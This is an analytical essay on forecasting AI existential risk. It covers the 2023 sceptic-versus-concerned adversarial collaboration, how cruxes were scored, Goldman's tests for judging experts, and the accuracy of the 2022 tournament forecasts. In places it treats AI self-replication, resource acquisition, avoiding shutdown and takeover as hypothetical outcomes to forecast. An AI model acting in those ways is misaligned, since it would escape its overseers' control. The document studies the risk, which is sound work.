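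The 11 sceptics had all taken part in the tournament and given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The organisers chose sceptics who had explained their forecasts well and worked well with others. For the concerned group, they recruited 11 safety specialists and well-informed generalists whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the members of this group.

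Participants worked from 1 April to 31 May 2023. The organisers asked for three to ten hours a week and paid by the hour, but some people did more without pay. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The sceptics began by reading *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series of essays arguing that AI could make this century the most important in history, and other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff had suggested. Most also attended three one-hour sessions where they could question experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The concerned participants had less suggested reading and no such sessions, so any bias in the project would have favoured the case for worry.

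Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator asking follow-up questions. Between calls, participants argued on a private forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. This format was much closer to what McCluskey had wanted than the tournament was.

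### How the estimates changed

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Highest after |
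|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 55% |

Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one made no change. Their median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group showed no consistent shift. None of the 11 finished above 2%. This result is surprising if careful thought about the arguments usually makes people worried, because the sceptics were capable people who spent about two working weeks on the subject, much of it on material chosen by people who were worried.

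Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. If each of the six had been equally likely to move up or down, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would have been only about 3%. Three of the six said they had become more hopeful about how governments and the public would respond to AI, so the sceptics' arguments probably weren't the main reason for the change. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, and another went from 25% to 20%, the same change as the group's median. GPT-4 had appeared only weeks before the project began, and politicians were starting to talk about AI risk.

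Only one of the other three gave a reason that sounds like an argument from the debate. This person had come to better understand how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another gave no reason. The third had come to think that AI might take over without causing extinction or collapse. Most definitions of existential catastrophe include a permanent takeover, so this person's lower estimate doesn't necessarily mean their outlook improved.

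The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points and the sceptics' rose by only 0.02, but the two changes are much closer in size when measured in odds. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, while the sceptics' rose by a fifth. The Harvard audience's odds rose more than the sceptics', by a factor of about 1.3, after an hour with Soares, even though the sceptics spent around 80 times as long on the subject. The comparison is rough because the Harvard audience was already worried, but it gives no sign that people's worry grows steadily with the time they spend.

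### Whether the groups understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested Alexander's explanation by asking everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' arguments included that killing everybody is very hard, that extinction by 2100 would need many separate things to go wrong, and that theory shouldn't count for much without real examples. The concerned participants attributed nearly the same arguments to them. The sceptics correctly named the concerned side's arguments as rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence, and the commercial pressure on developers to be careless.

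The sceptics did not attribute to the concerned group the argument that survival, too, would require many things to go right, although Rosenberg and colleagues put it first in their list of the group's arguments. The omission matters because much of the dispute is about whether disaster or safety would require more things to happen. But only one concerned participant seems to have put the point in this form, so the sceptics may have preferred other arguments when they had to choose three.

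Most participants were satisfied with the other group, but three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and one sceptic was dissatisfied with the concerned group. Some said that the other side still misunderstood them.

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that a failure to understand the arguments is probably not the main reason for the disagreement, though they allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer to reach. Someone who shares Alexander's view could say that 80 hours is still too few, but that would hold people who stay calm to a much higher standard than the many who say they became worried after reading a book or having a few conversations.

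### How to score a crux

If the groups understood each other, perhaps they disagreed about what would happen over the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues and the participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four.

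For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened. Take a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some encouraging event a 20% chance. If the event happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. These figures fit together because the two later estimates average out to today's:

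25% = 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%

The event is unlikely, but it would be excellent news if it happened and mildly bad news if it didn't. Learning the answer would move this person's estimate up or down by about 7.5 percentage points on average.

Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic score instead of percentage points, because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their score is the amount of uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. For a probability p, the uncertainty is:

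H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is zero for someone who is certain either way and highest for someone at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, the person's uncertainty at 25% is 0.244. After they learn the answer, it will be 0.101 if the event happened and 0.264 if it didn't. The average weighted by the probability of each answer is about 0.232, so learning the answer is expected to remove about 0.013, or 5% of the original uncertainty. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all of it.

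For the median concerned participant, the best question was about as informative as this example. The median sceptic was much less uncertain to begin with, and the best question was expected to remove nearly 10% of that uncertainty. These figures are hard to judge because nobody had scored questions about AI this way before. But the years to 2030 were less than a tenth of the time left until 2100, so nobody should have expected events in those years to settle the matter.

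Some popular topics were nearly useless as cruxes. For the median person in both groups, it would make no difference whether the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, whether the government required tests before AI systems were released, or whether AI wrote published review articles and popular apps. Participants disagreed about what explosive growth would mean. Ten said a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said it would make them less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that AI was very powerful, and others as a sign that people could control it.

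The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more in 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares and Shah, would say that their estimates had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question wouldn't change their estimates at all.

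Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, rather than simply defer to their friends. Even so, each side gave far more weight to its own authorities, which helps explain why eight weeks of debate with the other side had so little effect.

### The best shared crux

One question stood out as likely to narrow the gap. It was whether METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Counting both its ten-minute and one-hour versions, this question was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

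Rosenberg and colleagues worked through the numbers for a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now if evaluators find these abilities, and less if evaluators don't. To calculate the average result, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a single 22% chance that evaluators find the abilities. That chance gives an average gap of about 21.7 points, roughly 5% smaller than today's. The researchers report 21.48 points, apparently because they applied the percentage from their logarithmic score to the gap in points.

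Even this small narrowing depends on how one combines the forecasts. If Yael is right that the chance is 31.5%, the gap between their estimates will average 22.7 points, the same as now. If Blake's 15% is right, it will average about 20.9 points. Blake's estimate hardly depends on the answer, and Yael can't expect her own to fall on average, so she has no reason to expect the answer to bring their estimates closer.

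A much better crux is possible in principle. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if explosive economic growth happened by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether that growth will happen, so by 2030 they will agree almost completely. Nobody in the project found a question like that. The participants disagreed about many near-term events, but learning what happened would not resolve most of their disagreement about catastrophe.

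If evaluators found the three abilities in the shared crux, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.10% to 1%, whereas eight weeks of argument raised it by a fifth. The median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, so the crux added little to the expected narrowing. But the tenfold rise suggests that these sceptics were open to some evidence, and wanted to see a dangerous ability in a real system before they gave much weight to a theory that predicts one.

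The concerned participants were less sure what such a finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer than expected. Others thought it would be reassuring, because evaluators would have caught the problem by 2030, when there might still be time to respond.

People could also disagree about whether the event in the question has happened. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the project asked whether it would be enough for copies of a model to restart one another, or whether the model would have to break into secure computing centres, which would be much harder. One sceptic pointed out that a model might meet all three conditions "only barely". A laboratory test in which a model copies itself, or resists shutdown in a staged scenario, wouldn't be enough by itself, because evaluators would have to conclude that leading models have all three abilities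 and can avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. People who already expect danger may therefore count a borderline case that sceptics dismiss.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought AI would very likely outperform people by 2100 in more than 95% of the kinds of mental work that matter to the economy, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force that decides the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

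The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. They took self-driving cars as evidence that the last few difficult tasks can take far longer than the rest. They expected robots to lag behind software, and thought an AI would need a strong physical presence to gain power over the world. They also gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 4%, that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not use it widely, perhaps because of its cost or a collective decision.

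At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and average life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned group's median | Sceptics' median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

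The medians for the separate periods don't have to add up to the median for the whole thousand years, because a different person can give the middle estimate for each one.

Timing is only part of the disagreement. The two groups also feared different outcomes within the broader set. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that human misuse of AI would make life much worse by 2100, while the concerned group gave 2%. For AI deliberately causing extinction by then, the concerned group's median was 12%, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. It is also easier to agree that something will probably go badly wrong within a thousand years, since nobody has much evidence about the year 2700. Many participants said that their long-range forecasts deserved little confidence.

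The two groups still disagreed when the question included catastrophes that some people would survive. The organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within any five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median was 1%, and the other group's was 32%.

Many of the sceptics nevertheless thought the danger was serious. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. So people can think about AI risk for a long time and end up worried about it without giving estimates close to those Herd has in mind.

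### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals as humans spread across the world, and expected something similar once AI became much more capable than people. They were also more willing to trust arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for predicting the future.

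This fits the view that prior beliefs decide the outcome, but the project can't show that the concerned group trusts theory in general. As one commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out, they might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look more like special pleading. Another commenter thought the difference might come from the positions themselves. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will come, which takes several steps. Asking both groups to judge long arguments on unrelated subjects would help separate these explanations.

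### How far the results apply

The organisers chose all 22 people because they disagreed strongly. The sceptics had also kept their estimates below 1% through four months of the tournament, so their group excluded anyone the tournament had persuaded. This probably excluded few people, because the tournament changed few minds. But the project provides little evidence about people who have never thought about AI risk, or whose estimates lie between the two groups. The sceptics weren't newcomers to the subject, and it was newcomers whose views changed most at Harvard.

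The study also had no control group. Eleven similar sceptics who followed the news for those eight weeks but skipped the debate might have raised their estimates just as much, or lowered them. Without such a group, nobody can tell whether the news cancelled out a small effect of the debate. People who join a debate as members of a sceptical or concerned team might also find it harder to change their minds than people who read the same material alone.

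The sample is large enough to cast doubt on a big effect, though. If 80 hours of study took half of all such sceptics above 2%, the chance that none of 11 would do so would be about 1 in 2,000. An effect too small to take many people past 2% could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Forecasters who gave higher estimates

In another project, superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's step-by-step report on power-seeking AI and gave a probability for each step. Their overall estimate was far below Carlsmith's, which by then was above 10%. As in the eight-week debate, superforecasters worked through a careful case for the risk and still thought it unlikely.

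Yet some forecasters with strong records are much more worried. In 2022, Sempere's forecasting group, Samotsvety, published a combined estimate of a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. A takeover needn't kill everyone, so this isn't directly comparable with the tournament's 0.38% for extinction, but the different wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

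On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe on roughly the tournament's scale was 6% in summer 2022, about three times the superforecasters' figure. By July 2023, it had risen to 15% during a year of startling new AI systems, but the few tournament forecasters whom the institute asked again mostly hadn't changed theirs.

A good forecasting record therefore doesn't by itself lead people to a low estimate. Alexander suggests that Metaculus gives higher numbers because it is popular with people who already worry about existential risk. The same may be true of Samotsvety, whose members have close ties to effective altruism. Only 9% of the tournament's superforecasters had ever attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 42% of the experts. These figures can't show whether people at the meetups had learned something the superforecasters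 missed, or had gone because they were already inclined to worry.

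## Whose estimates deserve more weight

Forecasting an AI catastrophe takes several kinds of knowledge that one person rarely has. People who build AI systems know best what those systems can do now. Safety specialists know more about how a system ends up with unintended goals and how it responds to attempts to correct it. Historians, officials and security experts know more about whether governments and companies would notice trouble and respond in time. Forecasters have practice in turning mixed evidence into a probability.

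Which kind of expertise matters most depends on which step in the argument for AI risk is weakest. The estimates of people who build AI deserve more weight if the main doubt is whether AI will surpass people. But if the doubtful step is how society would respond, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, a degree in machine learning is little help in judging the risk.

Even the people who build AI are not obviously good at predicting its progress. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI experts, notes that experts on politics had predicted events less accurately than crude extrapolation. It also gives a reason for optimism about predicting AI, which is that progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been regular over long periods.

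AI researchers' forecasts have been less steady than that. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys a year apart. The median date for the full automation of human labour moved from 2164 to 2116. ChatGPT was released between the surveys, so some revision was reasonable. But the two medians in the later survey were still 69 years apart, even though machines that outperform people at every task could do every job. This suggests that many respondents were guessing.

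### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between experts who disagree. He suggested looking at their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records. He also distinguished people who know the true answers in a field from people who know its evidence and arguments well. Safety specialists clearly know the evidence and arguments about AI risk well, but the novice wants to know whether they also know the true answers.

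A novice usually can't check an expert's premises but can watch experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, that is some evidence of greater expertise, though Goldman warns that polish and quick replies prove little. Safety specialists do better on this test than the people whose quips Russell collected. They do only as well as the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, because those sceptics could state most of the opposing case and still rejected it. The test also favours whichever side has more people preparing answers, which was Sempere's worry.

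Agreement among experts counts only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, treating each expert's belief as evidence. The weight of a second expert's agreement depends on how much more likely it is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose the first expert's belief triples a novice's odds that the danger is real. An equally reliable expert who worked independently would triple them again, to nine times the original odds. A disciple who would have copied the first expert regardless would leave the odds unchanged, and so would a hundred such disciples. The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this principle doesn't always hold. For example, a disciple who chose the right teacher for good reasons does provide some evidence. Goldman's method can allow for that, because such a disciple is more likely to follow a teacher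 who is right.

Many safety specialists have read the same books, worked at the same few organisations and met at the same events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, even though they don't simply adopt a leader's views. The tournament's superforecasters also shared methods and worked in teams. AI researchers are the largest and most scattered group, and they disagree widely. Sarma and colleagues observe that even people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. Goldman thinks counting the people on each side can't settle a question when the numbers are fairly even. The range of estimates still makes extreme confidence in either safety or doom harder to defend.

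Goldman treats credentials as a record of earlier experts' agreement that someone has mastered a field. AI researchers have the best credentials in building AI, but there is no degree in estimating the chance of extinction. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award split two to one on whether the risk is serious. Superforecasters earn their credentials through accurate forecasts, though of nearer and more ordinary events.

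To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. AI developers have a great deal of money at stake, and safety specialists have careers that depend on AI being dangerous, so judging by interests favours superforecasters. But Goldman adds that a whole field can share a bias, which is harder for outsiders to see. Superforecasters may share one too, because short-range questions may reward people who expect little to change.

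Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see who was right. Some forecasts about AI can already be checked this way.

### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the short-run questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares those answers with the participants' predictions. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI's progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

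| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
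| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

An event with a 2.3% probability still happens about once in 43 times, so one surprise is weak evidence against a forecast. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but these four happened largely because language models improved faster than expected. They are therefore closer to a single test, which favours the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of between two and four. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would favour that view by about 65 to 1.

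On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and superforecasters came closer than experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts may simply expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to progress fast.

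Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts on their own subject. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the third percentile of participants. These results give a novice reason to trust either group over their own guess on questions like these, but no reason to prefer one group to the other.

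Neither group's forecasts were very impressive. Individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which such rules tend to predict well.

The institute also found that every correlation between accuracy and views on long-term risk was close to zero, so neither worried nor calm participants can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. The analysis could have missed a weak link, because 38 questions measure skill only roughly and few of them concerned AI.

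AI experts and forecasters don't rank in the same order in every contest. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and scores rose faster than they expected. The order in his 2023 follow-up was the reverse of the tournament's. The forecasters' predictions were too low again, but those of AI experts were even lower, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

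People who fear AI can also forecast its progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, three quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at everything would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of machine learning research and fairly close on two other tests, but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

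The same people predicted AI's effects on the world less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Epoch AI had no comparison group of people who weren't worried about AI, so these results can't show that worried people predict more accurately. They do suggest that predicting how fast AI will improve is a different skill from predicting how people will respond.

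Superforecasters were wrong about AI capabilities in 2022, but they have since responded to the evidence and caught up. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Over nine months, superforecasters also raised their forecast of AI's overall impact about twice as much as experts did.

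### From short questions to the year 2100

The superforecasters could have underrated AI's abilities without badly underrating its danger. When they supposed that AGI would exist by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose only to 1%, so even complete certainty about AGI would have closed only part of the gap with the AI experts. To have badly underrated the risk, they would also have to be wrong about what happens after AGI arrives, which benchmark scores don't measure.

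The mistake is still relevant. In their written reasons to the Forecasting Research Institute, both optimists and pessimists on the 2026 panel said that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and societies get less time to adapt. A forecaster who was wrong about Olympiad mathematics because they trusted precedent also has some reason to trust it less elsewhere.

The longer gap is between questions about the next few years and a question about 2100. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* examines old forecasts of that length for lessons. The researcher learned little, because the forecasters had often been too vague to check and had rarely given probabilities.

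*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) is a rare exception. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked forecasters how likely each of about twenty candidates was to openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked how likely countries' borders were to change. By 2022 he could score the answers by squaring the gap between each probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

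| Subject | Specialists' average error | Others' average error |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secessions | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists forecast more accurately on nuclear weapons, while the small difference on borders could easily be chance. Everyone was less accurate on longer-range forecasts, and accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. The samples were tiny, with 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997.

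Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger they studied. Specialists on nuclear weapons did overestimate the danger, but by less than others did. So studying a danger doesn't always lead people to exaggerate it more than others do, which counts in favour of safety specialists' estimates.

Yet this study doesn't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate for extinction. Tetlock chose events that were uncommon but not extremely rare. Within 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. Forecasters had to round their answers to the nearest ten percentage points, so both extinction estimates would have become zero. The researchers also found that a single nuclear war before 2022 would have wiped out the specialists' advantage, so a record on rare events can depend heavily on luck.

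If the danger were the same every year from 2022 to 2100, 0.38% would mean a yearly chance of about 1 in 20,000 and 3% would mean about 1 in 2,600. Nobody's record of forecasting elections or benchmarks shows that they can tell those apart. Even waiting until 2100 would hardly help, because survival has a probability of 99.62% under the lower estimate and 97% under the higher one. Survival would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.03, and someone who began by thinking the two equally credible would end up 50.7% confident in the lower one.

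### Raising an estimate before reading anything

Someone who has never studied the arguments might reason that people who study AI risk usually end up worried, and that their worry rests on good evidence, so studying it would probably lead to the same well-founded worry. They might then conclude that they should be worried now and can skip the reading.

The shortcut relies on what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the reflection principle in 1984. For a claim H and any probability r:

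P(H, supposing that my later probability for H will be r) = r

If you knew that you would put the chance of rain at 80% after reading tomorrow morning's forecast, you should put it at 80% tonight. When you don't know what you will think later, your estimate now should be the average of the estimates you might reach, weighted by how likely you are to reach each one, which is the rule Yudkowsky derived. This principle holds only if you expect to learn something and to reason well about it, so expecting a month with a cult to change your beliefs is no reason to change them now.

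Suppose a reader puts the risk from AI at 0.1% and thinks that studying the question would either leave their estimate there or raise it to 20%. How much that should change their estimate now depends on why they think other people became worried.

| What the reader believes | Estimate they should hold now |
|---|---|
| An 80% chance of ending at 20%, always for good reasons | 16% |
| A 10% chance, because worried people were mostly inclined to worry already | 2.1% |
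| A 10% chance, and half of such changes would have nothing to do with the truth | 1.1% |

People who think carefully about AI risk are partly self-selected, so their worry is weaker evidence that the reader will come to worry too. People can also be persuaded for reasons unrelated to truth, so expecting to worry later is a weaker reason to worry now. Together, these two effects lower the estimate from 16% to about 1%.

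The result is still eleven times the reader's initial estimate. Ten per cent may be too high for a committed sceptic, since none of the 11 sceptics in the 2023 project ended with an estimate above 2%, but newcomers may be easier to persuade.

Someone who has used the shortcut to move to 16% still has a reason to do the reading, since only the reading would show whether they should go on to 20% or back to 0.1%.

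The same rule applies to worried people. If they expect to find good reasons to lower their estimates, as six concerned participants in the 2023 project lowered theirs, they should lower them now. But some of those six were reacting to news about governments and the public, which a worried person today may already have taken into account.

A change of mind is connected to the truth only if fewer people would have become worried had the danger not been real, which is the test Goldman applies to experts who agree. People who raise their estimates after moving to the Bay Area because their new friends expect it would probably have done so even if the danger weren't real. Bengio's change depended more on facts, because he was reacting to what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do. But readers can look at those systems directly, and would be counting the same evidence twice if they treated the systems and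 Bengio's reaction as separate reasons for alarm.

### Whether to defer to safety specialists

Few people can spend months studying AI risk, and if the rest defer to no one, they have only their first reaction, which has no track record. Safety specialists know the arguments and the usual objections better than anyone else. In Tetlock's research, nuclear specialists made better predictions than outsiders over 25 years, which shows that people who study a danger can be better at predicting it.

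Nuclear specialists could study several countries that had already built the bomb and learn which signs had mattered. Tetlock and colleagues thought expertise would help only where experts get the feedback they need to turn knowledge into accurate judgements, and nobody gets such feedback about AI takeovers. The AI experts who were less surprised by the Olympiad result are also a different group from the safety specialists who give the highest estimates, so that result doesn't by itself show that the safety specialists are reliable. The safety specialists were also more worried than most people before they entered the field. Their estimates therefore deserve some weight, but less than those of specialists in a field that people enter without already believing its main conclusion.

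A novice could combine the groups' estimates instead of choosing between them. The Forecasting Research Institute found that this worked well on the tournament's short questions, where the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But when estimates are this far apart, different ways of giving them equal weight produce very different results. The final medians in the 2023 project were 0.12% and 20%. Their ordinary average is 10%. Multiplying their odds and taking the square root, which treats a tenfold difference as equally important anywhere on the scale, gives 1.7%. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the best way to combine forecasts depends on why people disagree. Simple averaging is enough if they share the same information and make random mistakes, but it can waste knowledge if each side knows something the other doesn't.

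It may be better for a novice to defer on only parts of the question. On the 2026 panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, so a novice can use that figure without choosing between the groups. If there is no danger without AGI, a risk estimate of 20% then implies a 25% chance of catastrophe once AGI exists, and one of 0.12% implies 0.15%. Nearly all of the disagreement is about the chance of catastrophe once AGI exists, and no group has a track record of estimating that.
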